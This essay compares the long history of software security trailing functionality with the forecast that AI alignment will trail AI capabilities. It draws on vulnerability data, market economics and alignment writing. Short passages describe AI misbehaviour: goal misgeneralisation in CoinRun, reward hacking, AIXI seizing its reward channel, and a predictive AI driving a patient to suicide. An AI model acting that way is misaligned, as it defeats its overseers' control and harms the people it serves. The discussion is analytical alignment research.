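# Software security has trailed software functionality: what this predicts about AI alignment and AI capabilities

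## The argument and its terms

Software security is the work of protecting programs from deliberate misuse. AI alignment is the work of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. For more than fifty years, developers have added functions to software faster than they have made it secure. Some writers on AI expect alignment to fall behind in the same way, with companies building each new generation of systems before anyone knows how to align it. Whether the history of software supports that forecast depends on why security fell behind and whether the same causes apply to AI.

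### The terms

Lecture notes for MIT's 2026 course on computer security describe airlines that let business-class passengers change their tickets at any time without a fee. In some reservation systems, "any time" included the period after boarding, so a passenger could board, move the ticket to the next flight, and repeat this indefinitely. The flaw was in the airline's rule, which the software enforced correctly.

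That gap in the rule was a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not want. The routine of boarding and then rebooking was an *exploit*, a working method for taking advantage of a vulnerability. The fix was to bar changes once the passenger has boarded. A fix that a software maker sends out after release is a *patch*. This one could take more than a line of code, since a computer at the gate had to start sending updates to the reservation system. Patches also have to reach the machines that need them. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier notes the delay between a vendor issuing a patch and customers installing it, and the many internet-connected devices whose software has no security team to write one.

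An *adversary* is an agent that searches a system for flaws and adapts to its defences. An example is a traveller who searches an airline's fare conditions for a gap, then searches for another when the airline closes it. The term excludes a traveller who rebooks after boarding by mistake.

In AI, *capability* is what a system can do when it tries, and *alignment* is the degree to which it pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. A taxi driver who knows every street is capable of taking the shortest route, but he is aligned with his passenger only if he takes it even when the passenger is asleep. An AI can also be capable without pursuing the intended goal. *IABIED Book Review*, an essay on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a 2022 experiment with a video game called CoinRun. Researchers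 rewarded an AI for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still went to the end and rarely got the coin. Going to the coin and going to the end had earned the same score during training, so the AI was not rewarded more for pursuing the intended goal.

*Reward hacking* is scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend, such as by tampering with the test. A teacher is reward hacking if their bonus depends on exam results and they fix pupils' wrong answers after collecting the answer sheets. The CoinRun agent was not reward hacking, because it pursued the wrong goal and its score suffered.

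*Security lag* is the delay between software gaining a function and developers making that function reasonably safe against attack. *Alignment lag* occurs when developers build AI systems of a given capability before they have methods good enough to align them.

"AI security" is a confusing phrase here because it often means protecting an AI system from hackers, for example by keeping thieves from copying the model. Alignment concerns what the system does when nobody has interfered with it. A company could keep a badly aligned model in a secure data centre, or align a model well and then lose it to thieves who retrain it for fraud. Security and alignment overlap when an AI system works inside its developer's network, since a misaligned system might look for vulnerabilities there as an intruder would.

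*Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* presents a proposal to work only on computer-security questions, on the grounds that questions about an AI's goals are hopelessly vague. If computers could resist malicious software as well as good ciphers resist code-breakers, the proposal holds, a program's intelligence and goals would not matter. The AI theorist Yudkowsky takes the opposite view in *AI safety mindset*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained alignment concepts. He treats an AI that does not want to do harm as the first line of defence, and containment as at best a backup. The forecast of an alignment lag concerns the AI's goals in Yudkowsky's sense, and it would be equally right or wrong in a world without hackers.

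### The argument in steps

1. In software, security has trailed functionality for more than fifty years.
2. Identifiable mechanisms caused this. Flaws piled up faster than developers repaired them, markets paid for functions before they paid for security, and secure design needed people who could think like an attacker, who were scarce.
3. Alignment is subject to the same mechanisms.
4. So alignment will trail capabilities.

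Someone could accept the historical record in step 1 and still dispute the causes in step 2, but most of the disagreement is over step 3. Step 4 also depends on the unstated assumption that nothing peculiar to AI offsets the mechanisms. The obvious candidate for such an offset is that people could use AI systems to speed up alignment research, as Kraus (2025) suggests in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book. Programmers trying to secure an operating system in 1990 had no comparable help. A reader persuaded by this can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth.

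The four steps also do not establish how long an alignment lag would last or how much harm it would do. Software has had a security lag for its whole history, and people have kept using software. Concluding that an alignment lag would lead to catastrophe requires further premises about how harmful a failure would be and whether anyone could repair it afterwards.

### Who has made the comparison

*The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008), which nearly everyone quotes, is not about AI but offers a small theory of why security lags functionality. Schneier wrote that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. In one of his examples, a customer collected her car from a dealership by giving the attendant her last name. Most owners would be glad of the convenience, but someone with the security mindset would wonder who else could have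 taken the car. Schneier suspected that this habit is much harder to teach than technical knowledge. He blamed its absence for bad voting machines, medical devices and internet protocols, whose designers were too busy getting them to work to notice how they might fail.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, applied the idea to AI. MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* argues that people who write about safe AI keep asking how their solution will work when they should ask how it will fail. One such solution was an AI that only makes predictions and gives text answers, choosing whichever answer it predicts will bring about the user's stated goal. A critic, Viliam Bur, tested this proposal with the question "How can I get rid of my disease most cheaply?" The AI could reply that the patient will certainly die soon. This answer would fully meet the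 designers' standard, because the patient would believe it and commit suicide, ending the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky's Arbital page applies the same suspicion to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a general intelligence that maximises the number arriving on its reward channel. Hutter pictured programmers controlling the channel and using it to train the agent. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that AIXI would collect more reward by seizing the channel. This is an extreme case of reward hacking, in which AIXI does exactly what its equations specify. Yudkowsky concedes that the AI version of the mindset differs from the security version, because an AI that turns out as intended is not an adversary. A commenter on the page objects that he compares the problem to facing an intelligent opponent without defending the comparison.

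In 2017, MIRI published two fictional dialogues between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Coral distinguishes the skill of imagining and blocking attacks from the rarer skill of distrusting one's own assumptions. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, comes closest to the argument about lag. Amber has invested in a company building drones to trade goods in countries with weak markets. The company plans to start thinking about security once it has a prototype and a pilot market, and its head worries mostly about competitors reaching the market first.

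Coral answers that nobody can add robustness to a system afterwards. She estimates that a careful project that attempts something new takes at least two years longer than a careless one, or 50% longer, whichever is less. A project that would take two years if done carelessly takes three if done carefully, and a six-year project takes eight. Coral is a fictional character, and she calls this estimate a very optimistic lower bound. Her reasoning is more useful than the number. If everyone has the same tools, a team can always turn a fast way of building carefully into a still faster way of building carelessly, so the careless team ships first.

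*Security Mindset* (elspood, 2022) brought practical experience of organisations into the discussion. Its pseudonymous writer had attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000. One client received a report of the same vulnerability every year because its developers kept writing filters against the last attack instead of fixing the cause. Across organisations, the most reliable predictor of the number of security defects found was how strongly the leadership backed security with incentives. Consumers often bore the cost of a breach, which made it an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than those who made the decision. elspood expected each of these patterns to matter for alignment.

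By the time of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, computer security had become one comparison among several, and the chapter "A Cursed Problem" also compares alignment to space probes and nuclear reactors. As Kraus summarises it, security defences must hold against every exotic case an intelligent attacker might find, and with a superintelligent AI the attacker could be the system the defences are meant to restrain. The book uses this to show that alignment is hard, not that it will come late. Hard problems get solved on time when people start early and spend enough. The forecast of a lag therefore needs the arguments about rivals and incentives from the 2017 dialogue and from elspood, as well as the argument about difficulty.

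### Two ways to read it

The comparison can mean two quite different things, and its defenders do not always make clear which they intend.

The *precedent reading* is that software is a powerful technology whose safety trailed its usefulness, so we should expect AI to repeat the pattern. The *mechanism reading* is that the history of software is evidence about why safety lags, and we should apply to AI only the causes that can be shown to operate in both fields.

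The precedent reading extrapolates from a single case, and its conclusion depends mostly on which case is chosen. Someone who starts from bridges will be more optimistic than someone who starts from ciphers, since, as Arbital notes, competent engineers designing in good faith usually produce a pretty good bridge, while most new ciphers turn out to be breakable. The same problem appears in an exchange over nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares list ways in which superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which do not copy or improve themselves. Kraus replies that nuclear weapons descend from lethal explosives and AI, so far, largely from fairly harmless chat assistants. Both observations are true, but neither settles how hard AI will be to handle. The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects more broadly that intuitions from older engineering fields fail altogether for neural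 networks.

Security has exceptions too. MIRI (2014) cites covert channels, which are ways of leaking information through parts of a computer not meant for communication. Researchers studied them successfully decades before anyone saw one in the wild. On the precedent reading, this is little more than an awkward counterexample, but on the mechanism reading, it is useful to ask which of the usual causes of lag was absent.

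The argument depends on describing a cause generally enough to look for it in another field, and precisely enough that one might fail to find it. MIRI's dialogue on ordinary paranoia describes the adversary's role in this way. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of those make it misbehave. A random input then has one chance in 10²³⁰⁰ of causing trouble. At a billion random inputs a second, the program would run until the end of the universe without a fault. An adversary who understands the program may be able to find one of the bad inputs anyway. On this account, the damage comes from the selection of rare failing states, and malice is only one possible cause of that selection. MIRI's sequel extends the point to any complex system under strong optimization pressure, whether from outside or within. The factual question for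 AI is then whether training, and the searching that a trained system does for itself, push towards failures that the developers did not foresee.

For each mechanism, we can ask whether it held back software security and whether it holds back alignment. The answers may differ between mechanisms. For example, if customers refuse to pay for a model that ignores their instructions, developers have a commercial reason to do at least some alignment work, so the market mechanism applies only partly to alignment. That would weaken the case for a lag but not the claim that flaws accumulate. On the mechanism reading, the security lag should also have shrunk wherever somebody removed one of its causes, and the evidence to test this already exists.

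## The record of security trailing functionality, and the debt it left

Until the late 1960s, people mostly protected secrets on a computer by locking the machine in a room and admitting only staff with clearance to read everything on it. Then computers gained a new function, serving many users at once, some of them at terminals miles away. The written record of security trailing functionality begins with the search for a way to keep those users out of each other's files, which a locked room could not do.

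### From shared computers to the Microsoft memo

By 1967 American government offices were buying shared computers in growing numbers, and the Defense Department asked a task force under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation how such machines could safely hold classified files. In the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), the task force concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which every user had clearance and sat at a guarded terminal, but not an open one, with uncleared users on ordinary communication lines. Operating systems, the programs that divide a computer among its users, had grown too large for anyone to test under every condition that might arise. The task force thought the most serious software risk was probably a loophole the designers had left without noticing.

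Security rules at the time banned contractors and military centres from running shared systems. The task force recommended relaxing the ban because engineers needed experience with these machines before they could secure them. If the task force was right, any new function comes with some security lag, because people learn how it fails by using it.

Two years later, an Air Force panel was more pessimistic. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that the designers of existing systems had planned only for accidents. They had dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic for the commercial customers who made up most of their market. The panel considered it futile to try to reach the security the Air Force wanted by patching known faults in such systems. It cited one large system that testers had broken into. The system's user and manufacturer then made more than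 250 changes to the operating system, which took 10 to 15 person-years of work over six months. A second test attack still succeeded with less than one person-week of effort.

The panel also estimated what each kind of repair would cost and how much it would raise the cost of a break-in. Breaking into an unrepaired system cost an attacker less than $3,000, an estimate the panel based on actual break-ins. Repairing every known flaw would cost about $500,000 and raise the attacker's cost to $8,000. Rewriting selected parts of the system, for $1.5 million to $2.5 million, would raise it to at least $100,000. Only a complete redesign, at $10 million or more, would keep the attacker out, and this estimate was a hope, since nobody had yet built such a system.

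The panel wanted a *security kernel*, a piece of software that checks every request a program makes to read or change data. It had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse completely. GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system that the panel examined, was too large for that, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including its supporting software. A prototype kernel would cost $8 million over six years. The panel estimated that the Air Force was already losing about $100 million a year to workarounds such as buying separate computers for secret and ordinary work.

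By those figures, the kernel was a bargain. Yet Schell (1979), the officer who had managed the study, later wrote a fictional memo from the enemy. In it, the enemy noted that the Americans had developed the security kernel but had recently stopped work on it, so there was no need to worry.

People often summarise the 1972 warning as one against "penetrate and patch". *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994) uses that phrase for the early practice of searching for flaws and removing them, a task that in most cases never ended.

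The public learned about the problem on the evening of 2 November 1988, when a *worm*, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, got loose on the internet. It broke into thousands of the roughly 60,000 computers then online. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) traced one of its routes to fingerd, a small program that reported who was using a computer. Fingerd copied each request into a fixed-length stretch of memory with a standard function, gets, that didn't check whether the request would fit. The worm exploited this with a *buffer overflow*, sending a request so long that the excess overwrote the part of memory that determined what the computer did next.

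The worm's other routes were features kept for convenience. One was a debugging option in the mail program, which many vendors and administrators left on because mail was hard to set up without it. Another was a list of trusted machines whose users could log in without a password. Intruders had abused that feature before, but administrators kept it because it saved so much typing.

Programmers at Berkeley published patches for all the flaws within about a day, which is fast even by present standards. The function `gets` stayed in C, however. Experienced programmers already knew it was dangerous, but it was about to become part of the language's official standard. Spafford predicted that people would keep using such functions and that new flaws would appear as memories of the worm faded. The C standards committee removed `gets` in 2011, 23 years after the worm.

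In the summer of 2001 the Code Red worm spread through a buffer overflow in the web server made by Microsoft, then the largest software company in the world. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates wrote to every Microsoft employee that when they had to choose between adding features and resolving security problems, they should choose security. Microsoft then stopped work on new Windows features for about two months while its developers took security training and reviewed old code. The memo is good evidence that Microsoft had been favoring features, because an executive has no reason to send that instruction to a company that already puts security first.

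Microsoft could not do much about software customers were already running. In January 2003 the Slammer worm used a buffer overflow in Microsoft's database software to infect at least 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but the owners of those machines had not installed it.

### Three flaws that outlasted their fixes

Individual disasters show that security was behind, but they are a poor measure of how far. Tracing particular kinds of flaw from their first description to the present helps measure the gap. Besides buffer overflows, two kinds that affect websites have long histories.

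*SQL injection* exploits the way a website sends commands to its database. Suppose a library's search page builds a database command by pasting in whatever title the visitor types. A visitor can type a quotation mark, which ends the title, and then a command to list borrowers' home addresses. The database cannot distinguish the programmer's words from the visitor's, so it returns the addresses.

In *cross-site scripting*, the victim is another visitor to the site. A forum might display each comment exactly as its author typed it. If a comment contains program code, every reader's browser will run that code as if the forum's staff had written it.

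| Kind of flaw | First described | First mass exploitation | Structural fix available | Rank in the 2025 CWE Top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 1972 | 1988 (the Morris worm, which infected fingerd) | 1960s (languages that check memory bounds); 2015 for much low-level software (Rust 1.0) | 5th, 11th, 14th and 16th, under four headings |
| SQL injection | 1998 | 2008 (automated attacks on hundreds of thousands of web pages) | 1997 (prepared statements in Java) | 2nd |
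| Cross-site scripting | 2000 | 2005 (the Samy worm on MySpace) | 2008 (automatic escaping in Django 1.0) | 1st |

*A Vulnerable System*, a history of information security, gives the dates when buffer overflows and SQL injection were described. The ranks come from the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) by MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the standard list of weakness types. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) listed no newer ranking as of late November 2026.

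A *structural fix* is a change of language, interface or design that makes a whole class of vulnerability impossible or rare. One example is a prepared statement, where the programmer sends the database a command with a blank in it, then sends the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command. Automatic escaping protects a web page similarly, by converting characters that a browser might treat as code into a form that it displays as text.

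The dates in that column are partly a matter of judgement. Languages that check every memory access existed before anyone had described a buffer overflow, but operating system developers generally rejected them as too slow or too restrictive. Rust was the first widely adopted language to offer memory safety at a speed these developers would accept, so I don't think they had a practical fix before 2015.

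Java programmers could prevent SQL injection with prepared statements a year before anyone published the attack. In July 2026, 28 years after publication, attackers were still exploiting a SQL injection flaw in the core of WordPress, the popular website software (Ullrich, 2026, *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)*). Cross-site scripting has also persisted. The Stack, a technology news site, counted more than 8,000 cases among the vulnerabilities published in 2025 and described the flaw as easily avoided. In September 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA was still urging software makers to eliminate recurring weaknesses at the source (Zorz, 2026, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*).

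In AI, an alignment lag means that developers lack good enough methods. SQL injection is a different kind of precedent, because developers had a method and failed to use it. Buffer overflows in operating systems are closer to the AI case, since for about four decades the known remedies required giving up more speed or control than programmers would accept. Anyone who forecasts an alignment lag from the history of software should say which of these histories they expect to repeat, because more research would help with a missing method but do little for one that developers ignore.

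MITRE (2026) explains that the Top 25 ranks weaknesses by how often they appear in published vulnerabilities and how severe those vulnerabilities are on average. This order can differ from how often attackers exploit them. In the 2025 list, SQL injection ranks second with four vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, while a related flaw, OS command injection, ranks ninth with 20. Buffer overflows would also rank higher if MITRE did not divide them among several categories.

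### Vulnerability debt

When Slammer struck, the flaw it used was still part of the world's *vulnerability debt*, the stock of flaws, known and unknown, that remain unrepaired in software already in use. This stock changes each year according to simple bookkeeping:

flaws next year = flaws now + flaws introduced − flaws repaired

Flaws enter the stock when people start using new code that contains them. They leave when owners install a patch or stop using the software. The equation omits discovery because finding a flaw only moves it from the unknown part of the stock to the known part.

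Under the equation, the debt can keep growing even if repair improves every year. A hypothetical country's software contains 10,000 flaws. In the first year, programmers introduce 3,000 more and owners repair 2,000. After that, the number introduced grows by 20% a year and the number repaired by 25%.

| Year | Flaws introduced | Flaws repaired | Flaws at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
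| 2 | 3,600 | 2,500 | 12,100 |
| 3 | 4,320 | 3,125 | 13,295 |
| 10 | 15,479 | 14,901 | 21,370 |
| 11 | 18,575 | 18,626 | 21,319 |

Yearly repairs do not exceed new flaws until the eleventh year, and by then the number of unrepaired flaws has more than doubled. In the tenth year, a security manager could truthfully report that yearly repairs had risen more than sevenfold since the first year, yet the country's software would still contain more flaws than ever.

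These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to come by. Nobody can count flaws that nobody has found. Anderson made the same point about the "tiger teams" that the government hired to attack its own systems. A team that broke in had revealed a flaw, but a team that failed would have shown only that the state of the system was unknown. (No known team had failed.)

Measuring how long flaws last helps researchers estimate indirectly how many there are. If flaws enter and leave at a steady rate, the number present equals the number that enter each year multiplied by the average number of years each one stays. If programmers introduce 1,000 flaws a year and each lasts four years on average, about 4,000 will be present at any time.

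### How long flaws survive

In one of the most careful measurements, *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied whether software goes sour with age like milk or improves like wine. They examined 15 releases of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are unusually devoted to security, over seven and a half years. For each of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, they searched old versions of the code to find when the flaw first appeared.

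Of the 140 flaws, 62% were already present in the first version studied. People took more than two and a half years to report half of these old flaws. But the estimated rate of new reports about the original code fell from roughly one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. The statistical model behind that estimate also suggested that people had found about two-thirds of the original flaws, leaving around 40 in place.

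So OpenBSD's security improved with age, at least in the code its developers left alone. That counts against the idea that security debt must always grow. But OpenBSD is a favourable case, since few projects have developers who audit old code for its own sake. A falling rate of reports can also mean either that fewer flaws remain or that people are looking less hard, and the reports alone are not enough to tell which.

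Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues studied a much larger sample in 2022, in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* They could not trace thousands of flaws by hand, so they used each project's records to estimate when programmers had written the lines of code that each repair changed. The method is unreliable for any single flaw but fairly accurate for the average of many. The average lifetime was about four years, but it varied widely between projects. It was about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the web.

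The flaws' lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, which implies that developers are no more likely to repair a ten-year-old flaw in the next year than one introduced last week. With an average lifetime of four years, about 78% of flaws would last at least one year, 37% at least four years, and 8% at least ten. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the flaws developers repaired each year were getting older, partly because the code itself was getting older.

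Both studies probably understate how long flaws last. They include only flaws that someone has found, and the undiscovered ones are likely to include some of the oldest. They also measure each lifetime only until developers fix the code, although customers may not install the new version for months.

A flaw can also sit unrepaired after its owner knows about it. Veracode, a company that scans other firms' software, defines "security debt" as flaws that have stayed open for more than a year. In its 2025 report, about three-quarters of organisations had such flaws, and half had severe ones. Veracode sells tools for reducing this debt, and an organisation with one old flaw counts the same as one with thousands, so the figures give little idea of how many there are. They do show that the difficulty of finding flaws only partly explains why they persist, since these organisations had the scan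 results and were busy with other work.

### What the counts measure

The evidence most often quoted on software security is the number of new entries in the *CVE* catalogue, the public list of disclosed vulnerabilities. The totals below are sums of the monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026).

| Year | CVEs published | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,647 | 68 |
| 2023 | 28,312 | 78 |
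| 2024 | 39,718 | 109 |
| 2025 | 47,801 | 131 |
| 2026, to the end of November | 106,057 | 318 |

Other counts for 2025 differ slightly. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, counted 48,196 vulnerabilities that year and attributed roughly 10,000 of them to three familiar kinds of flaw, including cross-site scripting and SQL injection. The total for 2026 was close to 100,000 by the middle of November. Even specialists did not expect this many. In May, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) raised the forecast for the whole year by half, to 65,632, and the actual total passed that in September.

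A CVE records that somebody found a flaw and reported it, so the 2026 surge does not show that software became more than twice as insecure in a year. Poleg (2026) points out in *Software vulnerabilities published per month* that the count depends on how many people are looking for flaws, how many organisations are authorised to issue CVE numbers, and how readily they issue them. The surge coincided with the arrival of AI models that can search code for flaws.

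CVE counts can rise because reporting changes, even when the software is no more dangerous. Linux's developers gained authority to issue their own CVE numbers in February 2024 and began assigning them to thousands of bug fixes, which Epoch AI warns inflated the totals for 2024 and 2025. Conversely, Ullrich notes that many flaws in WordPress plugins never receive a CVE number. The growth also has causes older than the recent surge. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* dates an earlier acceleration to October 2022.

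The severity ratings suggest that the extra searchers are not mostly reporting trivial flaws. In Epoch AI's data, CVEs rated critical rose from 3,986 in all of 2025 to 11,346 in the first eleven months of 2026, and from about 8% to 11% of the total. The rating often comes from the company that issues the CVE, so standards vary.

Attackers' use of vulnerabilities has grown much more slowly than the number discovered. CISA keeps a separate catalogue of flaws for which it has evidence of real attacks. According to SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026), the agency added 680 over three years, or about 19 a month. Its busiest month was March 2025, when it added 32 and the CVE catalogue grew by about 4,000. In August 2026 CISA added a similar number, 30, while the CVE catalogue grew by more than 12,000, about three times as much.

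That comparison makes 2026 look slightly better than it was, because it starts from the highest month in the series. August 2026 was still well above the three-year average. CISA also lists a flaw only after someone notices and reports an attack, which can take a long time, and many of the flaws it adds are old. Still, if the number of dangerous flaws had risen in proportion to CVEs, one would expect some sign of it by August. A more likely explanation is that attackers need only a few reliable exploits, and most newly published flaws are too awkward to use or are in software attackers do not care about.

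Vulnerability debt may fall even in a year of record CVE counts if developers write patches and owners install them. If owners cannot keep up, the debt stays the same size while more of it becomes public, including to adversaries. CVE counts do not show which is happening. According to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), the incident-response association FIRST advises organisations to expand their security work in line with the growth of their software rather than the number of CVEs.

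A related weakness of the historical cases is that each is famous because something went wrong. The 1988 worm reached thousands of the 60,000 computers on the internet, but most escaped, many because they ran other software. Hardly anyone studies those computers. No catalogue records the break-ins that programmers prevented in 1999 by using prepared statements. Someone who collects dramatic failures will therefore find plenty in any large industry, even one whose record is improving.

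This bias makes it risky to infer from such cases how insecure software is overall, but it weakens the narrower claim that security trails functionality less. SQL injection ranked second in 2025 because thousands of programmers made the same avoidable mistake that year, decades after a remedy became available, and not because people forget the websites that avoided it.

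## Why software markets pay for functionality first

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 Air Force study) argued that insecurity owes at least as much to bad incentives as to bad technology. In his view, companies that neglected security were often doing what was most profitable. Carelessness alone may therefore not explain why SQL injection has lasted, even though prepared statements take programmers almost no effort.

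### The race to be first

Much software becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which economists call a *network effect*. When developers began to expect the PC to outsell the Mac, they wrote their programs for the PC first. The wider choice of programs drew more customers, who in turn drew more developers. Software also costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so the company with the most customers can spread the cost of writing it over the most people.

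Customers then find it expensive to leave. *Economics*, a 2020 chapter of Anderson's textbook, gives the example of a firm that pays $150 for each of its 100 staff to use Microsoft Office, or $15,000 in all. The firm could move to a free program, but it would have to convert its files and retrain its staff. It will leave if the move costs less than $15,000, and Microsoft can raise its price if the move costs more. Switching costs also protect a vendor whose product is insecure. If a rival's safer program sold at the same price and would save the firm $12,000 in break-ins, but switching would cost $20,000, the firm would do better to stay.

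In a market like this, one company tends to win most of the customers, and an early lead is very valuable. Anderson quoted what people called the Microsoft philosophy, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considered it perfectly rational. A company that spent another year on security might have a better product but find that customers had already chosen a competitor's.

Security could also put off other companies whose programs a platform needed, because programs are harder to write when the platform restricts what they may do. Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support. Windows NT had access controls, but they were often irrelevant because most applications ran with administrator privileges.

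Sometimes the security work fell to users instead of the vendors' allies. In the mid-1990s, while Microsoft and Netscape were competing for the browser market, they adopted an encryption system that left users to judge whether a website's certificate was trustworthy. An alternative, SET, would have required banks to issue a certificate to every customer who wanted to shop online, which would have cost too much. The cheaper system led to phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted site to collect passwords.

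If the race is the cause, we would expect vendors to add security after they win. Anderson's chapter describes this pattern in IBM mainframes, telephone exchanges, early mobile phones and Windows. Later releases of Windows had fewer exploitable vulnerabilities, and those vulnerabilities were shorter-lived. But some of the new protection served the vendor. The security researcher Peter Gutmann pointed out that much more effort went into protecting premium video than into protecting users' credit card numbers.

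The race between platforms therefore explains a delay in security better than permanent neglect of it. It also explains little about the security of a library's search page, which has no rival platform.

### Buyers who cannot tell good from bad

A library that commissions a search page can check whether the page finds books, but few librarians could check whether it resists SQL injection. The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in 1970, using the used-car market as his example.

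In Anderson's version, a town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. A buyer with an even chance of getting either kind might offer the average, $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come up for sale. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

Owners of good cars still have them if they don't sell, whereas a software company has to decide whether to build the good version at all. If securing an accounting program would add $20 to its price, and buyers can't tell it from a cheaper rival, the company has no reason to secure it. According to Anderson's chapter, people choosing between antivirus programs in the 1990s bought the $10 one over the $20 one.

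The economists Hahn and Layne-Farrar pointed out in *The Law and Economics of Software Security* (2006), an article that Microsoft partly funded, that copies of a program, unlike used cars, are all identical, so the buyer's difficulty is comparing one program with another. This should make security easier to judge, because a competent test of one copy is informative about all of them. Used-car buyers eventually got warranties and vehicle-history reports, and software buyers could similarly get independent security ratings.

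The available security ratings were disappointing. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating products, the vendor pays the evaluator and can shop around for a lenient one. Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them. BITS, a laboratory that certified products for online banking, approved one product in its first three years.

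An earlier American scheme is harder for the lemons theory to explain, because the buyers had good information about security and still preferred functionality. In 1985 the Defense Department published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for secure systems, and the government did the evaluations itself. Companies built systems that met the criteria, but government agencies refused to buy them because they were slower and could do less than ordinary products.

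### Losses that fall on other people

Buyers who fully understand security may also decline to pay for protection that mostly benefits someone else. In early 2000, attackers took control of ordinary computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian observed that people might spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own computers, but would hardly spend $1 to stop those computers from attacking Amazon.

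In *Information Security and Externalities* (2007), Schneier describes how a software company weighs the extra developers and later release that security requires against the patches, bad press and lost sales that insecurity will bring. The company has no reason to count what its customers spend on firewalls, consultants and cleaning up after break-ins. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a report by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, warned that externalities may lead even rational American firms to underinvest in security.

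The best evidence that it matters who pays comes from Anderson's survey of cash machine fraud in several countries. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, and widespread fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

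That last detail suggests that the European banks had enough money but little reason to find out whether their spending worked. The comparison covers only four countries, whose banks also differed in other ways, so it is much weaker evidence than an experiment. But the difference in fraud is in the direction the theory predicts.

Shifting a loss away from someone can also make that person less careful. Hahn and Layne-Farrar note that American cardholders do not pay for purchases made with a stolen card number, which gives them less reason to guard it. The bank is clearly best placed to prevent fraud at a cash machine, but responsibility for a software attack is harder to assign, because the attack may succeed through the programmer's mistake, the customer's failure to install a patch, or an employee's bad password.

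### Sell first, fix later

Patches make early release more attractive because a vendor can fix flaws after it has started selling the product. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models how a vendor chooses between delaying a product to remove its flaws and releasing it early and patching it later. The choice depends on the size of the market, and a simplified version of the model shows why.

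Suppose that delay costs the vendor *d* dollars in lost sales for each potential customer. Releasing now costs *F* dollars to develop a patch, however many people use it, plus *h* dollars per customer in lost goodwill. With *N* customers, and *d* larger than *h*, the vendor saves money by releasing now if

dN > F + hN, or equivalently N > F / (d − h)

If *d* is $2, *h* is 50 cents and *F* is $1 million, the vendor should release early once it has more than about 667,000 customers.

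| Customers | Cost of delaying | Cost of releasing now and patching | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $200,000 | $1,050,000 | Delay |
| 1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,500,000 | Release now |
| 10,000,000 | $20,000,000 | $6,000,000 | Release now |

A carmaker pays for repairs on each car. If delay costs it $200 a car and a recall costs $300 a car, delay is cheaper whether it sells a thousand cars or a million. Software vendors pay most of the cost of a repair once, so a larger market gives them a stronger incentive to release early. Cheaper patching also strengthens that incentive, because a smaller *F* lowers the number of customers at which early release pays. Arora and colleagues found that a vendor that invests more in patching can enter the market sooner.

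In the version of *Sell First, Fix Later* published in 2006, a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because customers gain from using the product sooner, and the monopolist cannot charge them for all of that gain. The 2003 version also considered two competing firms. The one offering customers more value releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, and then spends more on patching. Its customers may be happy to accept more bugs at first in exchange for an earlier release and more patching later.

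People who never bought the product may object if attackers use its flaws against them. A patch also doesn't help customers who fail to install it, as happened with the Slammer worm.

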